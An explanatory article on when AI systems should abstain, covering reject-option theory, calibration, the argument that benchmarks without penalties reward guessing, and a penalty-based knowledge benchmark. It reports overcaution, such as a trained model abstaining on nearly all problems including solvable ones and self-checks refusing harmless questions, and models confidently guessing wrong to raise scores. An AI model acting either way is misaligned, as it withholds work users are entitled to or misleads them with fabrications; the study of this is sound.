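# When an AI system should abstain rather than answer

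## How a system decides between answering and abstaining

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can produce a fluent answer to almost any question, even with little relevant information. When it is unsure, it can answer anyway, answer with a stated doubt, ask for more information, or decline. Abstention is any response that withholds a definite answer because of uncertainty, including a plain "I don't know", a request for missing facts, or a hand-over to a person. Engineers who built machines to read printed numerals worked out the basic theory of abstention in the 1950s, and researchers now apply it to language models.

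Abstention differs from refusing a harmful request, though the two can look alike to a user. A model should refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent even if its answer would be perfect, whereas a model that abstains on a drug dose because it lacks the patient's weight should answer once it has the weight. Some researchers use "abstention" for both. *Know Your Limits* (2025), a survey of work on language models by Wen, Yao and colleagues, defines abstention as "the refusal to answer a query" and judges each case on three scores between 0 and 1: whether the question can be answered at all, how confident the model is in its response, and whether question and response fit human values. A zero on any of them means full abstention, and the designer decides how to combine the values in between. The first two scores concern uncertainty, but the third would still be needed if there were no uncertainty.

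Counting refusals made for other reasons as abstentions from uncertainty can spoil a measurement. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to fifteen models and asked for a probability with each answer. Fifty of the questions asked for a particular word in a well-known text, such as the fifth word of a chapter of *Harry Potter*. Most refusals came on these questions, and most of those refusals had to do with copyright. The scoring counted every refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence, regardless of the reason. The refusal rates are therefore a poor measure of caution about facts.

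### The reject option

The theory starts with *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957), by C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation. Chow's machine read numerals printed in magnetic ink on documents such as cheques. Printing deteriorates and electronics add noise, so the signal from a damaged 4 can resemble that of a 9. Chow therefore gave the machine a "reject" output in addition to one for each character. Each outcome had a penalty, and the penalties could differ, since reading a 4 as an asterisk may do less damage than reading it as a 9. When all errors have the same penalty, the machine minimizes the expected penalty by computing the probability of each character given the signal and choosing the most probable one, or rejecting if that probability is below a fixed level.

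Chow returned to the subject at IBM in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) and worked out how many correct readings are lost for each error that rejection prevents. Rejected characters go to a rescan or a human inspector, including some that the machine would have read correctly. As the machine rejects more characters, each further rejection prevents fewer errors. If it accepts only readings with at least a 1 − t probability of being correct, each further rejection at that point removes t errors on average. At an acceptance level of 0.9, rejecting another hundred borderline characters prevents about ten errors and discards about ninety correct readings.

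El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, credit Chow with some of the earliest studies of this problem and recast it as a pair of functions, one that produces answers and one that decides, for each input, whether to release the answer. For language models, this arrangement is usually called selective prediction. Its performance is described by coverage, the share of questions the system answers, and risk, the average loss on the answers it releases. If every mistake counts the same, one minus the risk is the selective accuracy, the share of released answers that are correct. Neither coverage nor selective accuracy means much alone, because a system can reach perfect selective accuracy by answering a single easy question and full coverage by guessing.

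El-Yaniv and Wiener studied which combinations of risk and coverage a system can achieve, and in particular whether it can guarantee no errors while still answering some questions. Their strategy releases an answer only where every candidate rule that fits the training data gives the same answer. If the list of candidate rules is finite and one of them is exactly right, the share of questions rejected shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. If the list is infinite, any learner that guarantees zero error may have to reject everything, and they construct a case where this happens even for rules as simple as a straight dividing line. Language models do not meet the favourable conditions, so they cannot realistically guarantee zero errors, and the designer has to decide how many to tolerate. One way is to fix a maximum error rate and answer as many questions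 as that allows. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) considers this approach alongside Chow's, which assigns a penalty to errors.

### The threshold

Suppose a right answer is worth b, a wrong answer costs c, and abstaining is worth a. If the probability of being right is p, answering has an expected value of

pb − (1 − p)c.

Answering beats abstaining when this exceeds a. Gathering the terms in p gives p(b + c) > a + c, and so the system should answer only when

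**p > (a + c)/(b + c).**

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, and the system abstains when its probability of being right is below it. This threshold is Chow's acceptance level written with gains in place of some of the costs. If b = 1, a = 0 and c = 9, a mistake cancels the gain from nine correct answers, and the threshold is 9/10, or 0.9. On average, an answer then gains half a point at p = 0.95, breaks even at 0.9 and loses one point at 0.8.

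Other scoring schemes are special cases. *TIAR* (2026) analyses one that gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Its threshold is 0.5, however difficult the questions are. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) chooses a threshold τ first, then awards 1 − τ for a right answer and −τ for a wrong one, so the expected value of answering is p − τ, where p is the probability that the answer is right.

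Most tests score abstaining as zero, so its value is easy to overlook. In use, that value depends on what happens next. If abstention passes the question to a specialist, and the result is worth half a point after deducting the specialist's time, the threshold in the nine-point example rises from 0.9 to 0.95. If the user needs some answer at once and abstaining loses a point, the threshold falls to 0.8. Somebody has to supply these values, and a model answering a stranger's question usually can't find out how much harm a mistake would do. A test can state the penalty in its instructions, but in experiments that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews, models abstained more as the stakes rose without following the threshold rule.

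To illustrate the threshold, suppose a model answers ten questions with confidences of 0.98, 0.95, 0.92, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35. The answers at 0.80, 0.45 and 0.35 are wrong and the other seven are right. The model's average confidence is therefore 70%, the same as its accuracy over the whole set.

| Answer only above | Answered | Right | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Total if a mistake costs 1 | Total if a mistake costs 9 |
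|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no threshold | 10 | 7 | 100% | 70% | 4 | −20 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 6 | 70% | 86% | 5 | −3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 4 | 50% | 80% | 3 | −5 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 3 | 30% | 100% | 3 | 3 |

Coverage can only fall as the threshold rises. Selective accuracy mostly rises, but it dips between 0.5 and 0.75 because the two answers that drop out there are right, while the wrong one at 0.80 stays in. With thousands of questions and reliable confidences, such dips would even out. The total score is highest at the thresholds the formula gives, which are 0.5 when the penalty for a mistake is one point and 0.9 when it is nine. The strictest setting withholds four right answers to stop three wrong ones, which lowers the total at the one-point penalty but raises it considerably at the nine-point penalty.

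### Why the probability has to be trustworthy

Chow's rule treats p, the probability that an answer is correct, as known. Chow assumed that the designer knew the statistics of ink and noise, but nobody has the equivalent for a language model. A system can only estimate p, so how well the rule works depends on how accurate the estimate is. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of answer as a partial fix.

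The rule requires calibration, meaning that 80% of the answers a model gives at 80% confidence should be right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) tested eleven models, most of them released in 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. On average the models reported 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The gap varied with difficulty, which makes it harder to correct than a uniform one. In one task, the models guessed a person's age at death and gave the probability that the guess would fall within a set number of years, which was checked against official life tables. For a margin of one year, the models gave a probability of 34%, while the true figure was about 10%. On easy questions, their confidence tended to be too low. A single confidence threshold would therefore release too many answers to hard questions and hold back sound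 answers to easy ones. The models built for extended reasoning were much better calibrated. On the life-table task, their mean confidence was 53.5% and their actual success rate was 54.2%, compared with 66.5% and 52.8% for the ordinary chat models.

Not all of the more recent models have closed the gap. ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored fifteen models by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Five did worse than a system that picks one of four options at random and always states 25%. The score depends on both accuracy and calibration, so it can't show which is at fault, but a model that scores worse than this baseline is clearly overconfident on at least some questions.

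A confidence score can be badly calibrated and still rank questions usefully. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and state a probability for each. After an audit, 87 remained. The average forecast was 62%, but the model solved nine, or 10%, with proofs that the proof checker Lean verified. Still, a randomly chosen solved problem had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen unsolved one 71% of the time, and four of the nine solved problems were among the 17 with forecasts of 75% or more.

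That ordering helps someone decide how to spend a fixed amount of computing time, but the threshold rule also needs probabilities that match actual success rates. An operator who trusted the forecasts and tried only the problems rated 60% or higher would have attempted 45 and solved seven. With enough scored results, the operator could convert the forecasts into observed success rates and apply the threshold to those. In this case no band of forecasts had a success rate above 38%, so a threshold of 0.9 would rule out every problem on the list. Nine successes by one model, some of them with related proofs, are too little data for a reliable correction, though the overconfidence is far too large to be chance.

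Rewarding the right behaviour does not supply the probability that an answer is correct. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* makes this point about its own scoring rule, and *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes an experiment that illustrates it. The experiment trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on school mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. Before training, the model was right on about 70% of the problems it answered. With a light penalty, it went on answering nearly everything. When the penalty set the threshold for answering at about a 0.90 chance of being right, two separate training runs both ended with the model abstaining on at least 99% of problems, including every one it had originally solved in eight attempts out of eight. A rule applied question by question would have answered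 those problems, but the model had in effect learned a single policy for the whole test.

A model that is well calibrated on average can still be miscalibrated on a particular question, and this can happen in three different ways.

A model's reasoning may not have settled when it gives its confidence. Developers usually cap the length of the reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards its final answer. If the model reaches the cap while its answer is still changing, its confidence applies only to a provisional answer. A similar problem arises when an argument looks nearly complete but isn't. Khaitan and colleagues found that high forecasts often rested on a plausible reduction of the problem to a simpler one, which the model mistook for most of a proof. The one conjecture it rated at 90% came down to a set of inequalities that it never established.

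The question may also be unlike any the developers tested the system on. Calibration is an average over a set of questions, so a figure measured on school mathematics is weak evidence of calibration on tax law. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the older field, calls abstention on such unfamiliar inputs novelty rejection. The model that produces the answer also produces the confidence estimate, so on these questions both may be wrong.

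Finally, the evidence that would settle the question may be missing. Hendrickx and colleagues use the term ambiguity rejection for abstention in regions where a model cannot recover the link between input and answer. One cause they give is that the input lacks the information needed, and more training examples of the same kind do not help. ConfidenceBench includes questions of this sort, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day, and the better models sensibly gave probabilities near 25%. But these questions had four options, so 25% was the right probability for a blind guess. An open question has no such baseline. And where no available evidence can show that any answer is right, nobody can score the answers or use them to check whether the stated confidence was accurate.

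### Before, during or after the answer

A system can decide whether to abstain at different stages, and it has different information at each one. Wen and colleagues sort the methods applied during use by whether they act on the question, while the model generates its answer, or on the finished response.

A system can decide whether to abstain before generating an answer by examining only the question. If a filter detects ambiguity, a missing fact or an unfamiliar topic, the system can abstain or ask the user to clarify. This saves the computation needed to generate an answer that would be withheld. Hendrickx and colleagues add that such a filter works with any answering system and makes the reason for a rejection easy to see. But because the filter doesn't examine the answer, it will pass a familiar-looking question that the model is about to get wrong.

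The system has more information to use during generation. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier, on the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) to predict, for example, whether its answer will be correct. Other methods use the probabilities the model assigns to its own tokens, or sample several answers to the same question and measure how much they agree. The system can also stop partway through its reasoning. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) uses a special stop action that ends the text and triggers a fallback.

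The system can evaluate an answer after generating it. It can compare the confidence with the threshold, ask the model to review its own response, or pass the response to a second model. By then it has already used the computation needed for the whole answer, and any fault in the confidence measure also affects the check. Wen and colleagues also cite work in which a self-check made models overly cautious about harmless questions.

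Developers can instead train the model itself to write "I don't know", with no separate checking component. The results in Wen and colleagues' survey are mixed. Several groups improved abstention by replacing a model's wrong or uncertain answers with "I don't know" in its training data, but others found that such training made models decline questions they could have answered. The studies also disagree on whether the training carries over to new subjects. The survey measures over-abstention as the share of answerable questions on which the model abstains. Selective accuracy does not reflect over-abstention, because it is calculated only from the questions the model answers.

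## A proposal to state the penalty for a wrong answer

Developers can train a model to abstain, but most of the tests they use to compare models give no credit for abstaining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a large part of why models still hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods. They propose telling the model, in the instructions for each question, how many points it will lose for a wrong answer. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, at Georgia Tech. The revised version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), keeps the theory and the survey of benchmarks, adds an experiment on four leading models, and corrects a slip in the size of the penalty.

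At the start of the preprint, Kalai and colleagues describe asking DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author. They told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

### Why some errors start in pretraining

A model first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which later training turns into an assistant. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model will make certain errors even if everything in its training text is true.

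The proof links two tasks, producing a valid statement and judging whether a given statement is valid. Take a collection that is half valid statements from the training text and half errors picked at random. A language model can sort them if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a fixed cut-off. An error that ends up above the cut-off is one the model misjudges, and also one it is fairly likely to generate. Kalai and colleagues derive the inequality

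**error rate ≥ 2 × (misjudgement rate) − V/E − δ.**

V and E are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. For birthdays, V/E is tiny because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and how often those statements occur in the training text. It should be small after pretraining, because if it were large, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions, and pretraining adjusts the model to make such improvements. So a base model will make errors wherever it can't tell valid statements from invalid ones. Where there is no pattern to learn, the misjudgement rate approaches one half and the bound on the error rate approaches one.

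Nobody can work out a birthday from other facts, so a model can know one only if it has seen it. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a model will face a birthday it hasn't seen by counting the facts that appear exactly once, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birthday mentions in a large sample concern a birthday that appears nowhere else in it, about a fifth of further mentions from the same source will concern birthdays that aren't in the sample. So in their example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The model may well have memorized the birthdays it saw once, but their number indicates how many others it never saw.

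The 20% floor is approximate because the full theorem subtracts δ and two other corrections, one of which shrinks as the number of training examples grows. If δ is zero, the floor is about 19% with a billion training examples and about 8% with a million.

The proof of this theorem, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, treats the unseen birthdays as if they were drawn at random after training, because a training method can't use answers it never saw. No method does better than chance on those birthdays. The supplement also constructs a learner that comes close to the floor by memorizing every fact it saw and guessing evenly among the possible answers for the rest.

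Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not remove the floor, because the theorem already allows for it. The theorem's learner abstains on each question as often as "I don't know" appears as the response to that question in the training text. But in this setting, that rate is unrelated to whether the learner has seen the answer, so the learner still guesses when it answers an unseen question.

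The floor applies only to facts without a pattern. Country capitals appear many times in the training text, so the theorem gives them a floor of zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Other errors occur because a model is poorly suited to the task. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, partly because it receives the word in chunks of several letters. A related reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Invented book and article references are harder to explain by rarity, since other pages usually mention a publication several times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. They also cite later experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely support the predicted link between facts seen once and hallucination.

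Under the theorem, a calibrated base model must make errors. This is compatible with Chow's rule, which needs calibrated probabilities, because the errors depend on how the system uses those probabilities. A base model whose training data didn't include someone's birthday may spread its probability evenly over 365 dates, which accurately represents the lack of information. When it generates text, it picks one of those dates and is nearly always wrong. A system that compared the same probabilities with a confidence threshold would abstain.

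### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

Later training is meant to remove these errors, and Vempala said in a talk, also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, that in principle it could remove all of them. According to the paper, it hasn't because the usual marking scheme makes abstaining a losing choice.

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model has a finite list of possible answers and at least one of them is right, it must give at least one of them a probability above zero. The expected score for that answer equals its probability, so answering with it beats abstaining, however unsure the model is. The general threshold formula gives the same result, since the threshold is zero when there is no penalty and no credit for abstaining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for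 general readers, returns to the birthday example, in which a blind guess has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point. Over thousands of questions, such guesses put a model ahead of one that answers "I don't know".

This proves only which behaviour earns the higher score. The scheme can cause hallucinations only if developers also build and choose models by that score. Kalai and colleagues say developers do this at every stage, from selecting data to selecting algorithms.

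To show how accuracy can mislead, OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older model's accuracy is two points higher, but its selective accuracy, the share of attempted questions it got right, is only about 24%, compared with 46% for the newer model. Even a penalty of a twentieth of a point per wrong answer would put the newer model ahead.

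Kalai and colleagues checked how common this marking is and found that nine of ten benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The benchmarks came from four prominent leaderboards, most of which they consulted in June 2025. Two of the leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing tests. The other two use their own tests. SWE-bench has 2,294 programming problems, and Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from dozens of academic fields.

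The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help solve the problem gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with faults such as factual errors gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below a hallucination. Language models also grade answers in several of the other benchmarks, and they sometimes accept long wrong answers, which slightly increases the incentive to bluff.

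Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but Kalai and colleagues explain that this can't be used to measure hallucination. A model that answered every question wrongly, with 0% confidence in each answer, would have no calibration error.

Ten benchmarks chosen for their influence are a small sample. They suit an argument about what developers aim for, but they do not represent testing as a whole. HELM, for instance, contains hundreds of tests, and in some of them "I don't know" is the right answer. One is BBQ, a test of social bias. One of its questions describes two people of different religions running from an explosion and asks which of them probably planted the bomb. The Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating in 2025.

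### Stating the penalty in the question

The remedy is to state a confidence threshold t and the scoring rule in the instructions. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With these values, the general threshold formula gives exactly t. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. At a threshold of 0, there is no penalty and the instructions are to make a best guess.

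The preprint mistakenly gives the penalty for a confidence threshold of 0.75 as 2, which would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above two thirds. The *Nature* version gives the correct penalty of 3.

Suppose a test has 100 questions. Two models each answer 60 correctly, and on the other 40 their best guess has a 25% chance of being right. One model guesses on all 40 and gets, on average, 10 right and 30 wrong, while the other abstains on all of them.

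| Stated threshold | Penalty per wrong answer | Model that guesses | Model that abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 0.25 | 1/3 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −20 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −200 | 60 |

Under plain marking, the guesser scores 70 and the abstainer 60. At a threshold of 0.75, the guesser's 30 mistakes subtract 90 points, so it scores −20 while the abstainer still scores 60. The two tie at a threshold of 0.25, which equals the chance that a guess is right.

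Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. Kalai and colleagues cite India's JEE, NEET and GATE entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT, and research on hallucination has used them too. Unlike most of that research, their proposal states the penalty in the question, whereas earlier work usually applied it only when marking. It also changes the benchmarks that developers already compete on instead of adding another specialist test.

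The table shows why telling the model the penalty matters. If the penalty isn't stated, neither fixed policy is best in every row, and developers would have to agree on one penalty for all purposes. A model that is told the threshold can guess in the first row and abstain in the last three, and so get the best score in every row. The choice of threshold then matters less, and according to the paper it could even be random. The paper acknowledges that a penalty matched to real harm would be better but calls this impractical, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the user.

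The *Nature* version calls a question "open rubric" if the scoring of errors and abstentions is clear to the test-taker, and "closed rubric" if it isn't. An ordinary accuracy test becomes open rubric once its instructions say that only right answers earn credit and that the model should guess when unsure. Kalai and colleagues also word the same incentive another way, with t points for abstaining and none for a wrong answer. With 75% credit for abstaining, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. They used this wording in their experiment because they thought it easier to understand.

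The preprint calls a model behaviourally calibrated if, at every stated threshold, it answers "I don't know" whenever its probability of being right is below that threshold. (The preprint's definition has "greater" where it must mean "less".) The model does not have to report a probability, which Kalai and colleagues count as an advantage because a remark such as being 1/365 certain of a birthday sounds unnatural. OpenAI adds that calibration can be easier for a weak model than for a stronger one. A model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one with a little knowledge has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

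A tester can check for behavioural calibration by asking the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the rates of right and wrong answers. The answers a model gives at a threshold of 0.5 but withholds at 0.75 should be right between half and three quarters of the time.

### The experiment in the *Nature* version

The paper's experiment, run in February 2026, was designed to show which kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. It used the SimpleQA questions and tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. In the method, the model answers twice, then judges whether its two answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first, and otherwise it abstains.

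The table shows the average score per question, first for the model alone and then with the consistency check.

| Model | No penalty, scoring not stated | Penalty of 1, not stated | No penalty, stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
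| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column shows ordinary accuracy, which the check lowers by between 3 and 13 points out of 100 for every model. A developer who looked only at that column would reject the check, even though it reduces errors in all four models. In the other three columns, the check helps every model.

The second column complicates the case for stating the penalty. The check already improves scores under a hidden penalty of one point, and for three of the four models it improves them more than under a stated one. Stating the rule makes a difference in the third column, where there is no penalty and the check no longer lowers accuracy. But the model follows a different procedure there, because it is instructed never to abstain and instead picks the better of its two answers. The small gains in that column therefore come from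 a second attempt at each question, and a developer would need a system that reads the scoring rule and switches between the two procedures.

Stating the penalty changed how the models behaved. With a one-point penalty and no check, stating the penalty in the instructions raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The models generally abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four had negative scores without the check, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" to everything. This agrees with the earlier experiments on stated penalties, and it means none of the four came close to behavioural calibration. These results do not show whether training on such penalties would fix this.

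Kalai and colleagues also repeated the comparison between the two smaller OpenAI models. With the scoring unstated, GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0% of the questions and o4-mini on 20.6%. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini rose to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini at 20.2%. Its abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, while its errors rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Only about one in eleven of the extra answers it gave was right. GPT-5-mini had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have got wrong, but those abstentions had put it behind o4-mini on accuracy.

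The experiment shows that a useful safeguard can seem to make a model worse when accuracy is the only measure. It does not test the larger claim that new scoring would lead to models that hallucinate less, because nobody trained or selected a model with the new scores.

### Limits and objections

The paper discusses several limits of its scheme. The scheme treats all mistakes on a question alike, though inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of a lift, and overstating that limit is worse than understating it. A test-writer could set a higher threshold for dangerous subjects, but with one penalty per question, a nearly correct answer would still lose as many points as a dangerous one.

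Long answers are a greater difficulty. Kalai and colleagues would count a biography as an error if it contains one or more falsehoods, though they note that it would be natural to consider degrees of error. If a biography makes 20 independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all 20 are true is only about 36%, so at a threshold of 0.5 the model should decline to write it. A biography that left out the least certain claims or marked them as doubtful would serve the reader better, but the scheme can't reward this because it scores every response as right, wrong or an abstention. They acknowledge that hedging, omitting details and asking questions are also ways to signal uncertainty. Their framework also doesn't cover questions whose meaning depends on something the user left out, such as whether "phones" means mobiles or landlines.

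Web search reduces hallucinations but doesn't make the proposal unnecessary, because the proof about right-or-wrong marking applies to any system, including one with search. When a search finds nothing useful, a guess still scores better on average than an abstention. Search also doesn't help much with mistakes such as miscounting letters. OpenAI argues that accuracy can't reach 100% in any case, because some real questions have no answer that anyone could find.

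A more practical problem is that people almost never state a threshold when they ask a question, which Kalai and colleagues concede makes closed-rubric tests closer to real use. A model could learn to follow stated penalties perfectly and still guess whenever a prompt doesn't mention one. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models don't settle what to do then, since they only rank a right answer above abstaining and abstaining above a wrong answer. The developer or operator would still have to choose a default threshold for ordinary conversations, and the experiment gives no evidence on whether a model that follows stated thresholds would also follow an unstated one.

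Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) reject the idea that better incentives could eliminate hallucination. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, they say they prove that hallucination is inevitable. For any list of models that a computer could enumerate, they construct a set of correct answers that differs from each model's output on at least one question. They also use the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given computer program will ever finish running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve it for every program, so any model that always answers yes or no will be wrong in infinitely many cases.

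Neither argument rules out a model that abstains. The halting proof applies only to models that answer yes or no. In the first argument, a hallucination is any output that differs from the correct answer, so "I don't know" would be one too, although it asserts nothing false. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

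That system is also nearly useless as a general assistant, and the impossibility results do have some force here. A program that always responds to halting questions and is never wrong must abstain on infinitely many of them. If it abstained on only finitely many, someone could add those answers by hand and solve the halting problem. Mohsin and colleagues recognize the choice between error and abstention when they write that refusing such a question "reveals incompleteness". So the two sides agree that no model can answer everything correctly, but disagree about whether an abstention counts as a failure. They also agree about marking, since Mohsin and colleagues list benchmarks that reward confident fabrication among the causes of hallucination.

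The *Nature* version gives a recent example of adoption, Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, which uses a "net score" that adds 1 point for a right answer and subtracts 1 for a wrong one. This corresponds to a threshold of 0.5, which Kalai and colleagues consider arguably better than the usual zero but not right for every use. The prompts may not tell the model about the penalty, since Kalai and colleagues suggest a sentence that testers could add to explain the scoring. The example is also a developer's own report, whereas the proposal is meant to change shared leaderboards.

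## A knowledge test that penalises wrong answers

Since November 2025, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis has run AA-Omniscience, a public test that deducts a point for each wrong answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), who introduced the test in *AA-Omniscience*, follow Kalai and colleagues in arguing that tests without a penalty encourage guessing. The results make up 15% of the company's overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, so developers have some reason to care about them.

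### Questions and grading

The original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined field of science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system using OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documentation and other authoritative sources, then revised or removed any that were ambiguous, too easy or tied to the wording of one source. Each question has a short, exact answer that few people outside the field would know. Examples include the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place (24.8), and the name of the person who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in epistemology (Carl Ginet).

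The model answers from memory, without web search or other tools. It is instructed to give only the answer, or to make clear that it doesn't know or needs more context, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". The scoring is only partly what Kalai and colleagues call open rubric, because the model is told that a mistake is worse than an abstention but not by how much. It therefore can't work out how sure it needs to be before answering.

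A second language model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For the coal question, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it lacks the required detail, and "28.0" is incorrect. A response stating that the model does not know who proposed the fake barns, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, counts as not attempted. The grader treats a hedged guess as an abstention, even when the guess includes the right name.

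### The index and the hallucination rate

Let c, p, i and a be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions. The main score, which Jackson and colleagues call the Omniscience Index and the company now calls the Net Score, is

**score = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a).**

The test score runs from −100 to 100. A correct answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses one, so the confidence threshold for answering is 0.5. Partially correct answers and abstentions both earn zero.

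The company also publishes each model's accuracy, the share of all questions it answers correctly, and its hallucination rate:

**hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a).**

The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, a count that also includes abstentions and partial answers. It is easy to misread as the share of a model's answers that are wrong, which is usually much lower.

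Suppose one model gets 55% of the questions right and has a hallucination rate of 59%. This means it answers 59% of the remaining 45% wrongly, or about 27% of all questions. A second model gets 45% right and has a hallucination rate of 4%, so it answers 4% of the remaining 55% wrongly, or about 2% of all questions. The first model's accuracy is ten points higher, but when the percentage of wrong answers is subtracted from the percentage of right ones, it scores 28 and the second model scores 43.

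Some of the first 36 models also ranked differently by score than by accuracy. GPT-5, set to high reasoning effort, tied with Grok 4 for the highest accuracy, at 39%. But its hallucination rate was 81%, which means it answered about half of all the questions wrongly and scored about −10. Anthropic's cheaper Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% right, but its hallucination rate was 26%, so it scored about −6. Only three models scored above zero, and the best of them, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth, but even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

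Jackson and colleagues also compared open models of different sizes. Larger models got more questions right but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates, so greater accuracy evidently does not guarantee that a model can identify the questions it would get wrong.

### Results in autumn 2026

Scores rose considerably over the following year, and in October 2026 the company released version 1.1 of the test. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 3,000 questions for this version. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected others that were ambiguous or contained errors, and added new ones. It also changed the grading model and warns against comparing scores directly between versions.

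The table gives results on version 1.1. Artificial Analysis published the October figures in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), the November figure in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and those for Claude Fable 5.2 on its leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The values marked ≈ are calculated from the published ones with the two formulas.

| Model and effort setting | Date | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net Score |
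|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | current leaderboard | 79% | ≈12% | ≈57% | 67 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 17 November | ≈65–79% | ≈12–21% | 59% | ≈45–67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 28 October | 58% | ≈4.5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 28 October | ≈65% | ≈17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 28 October | 48% | ≈2% | 4% | 46 |

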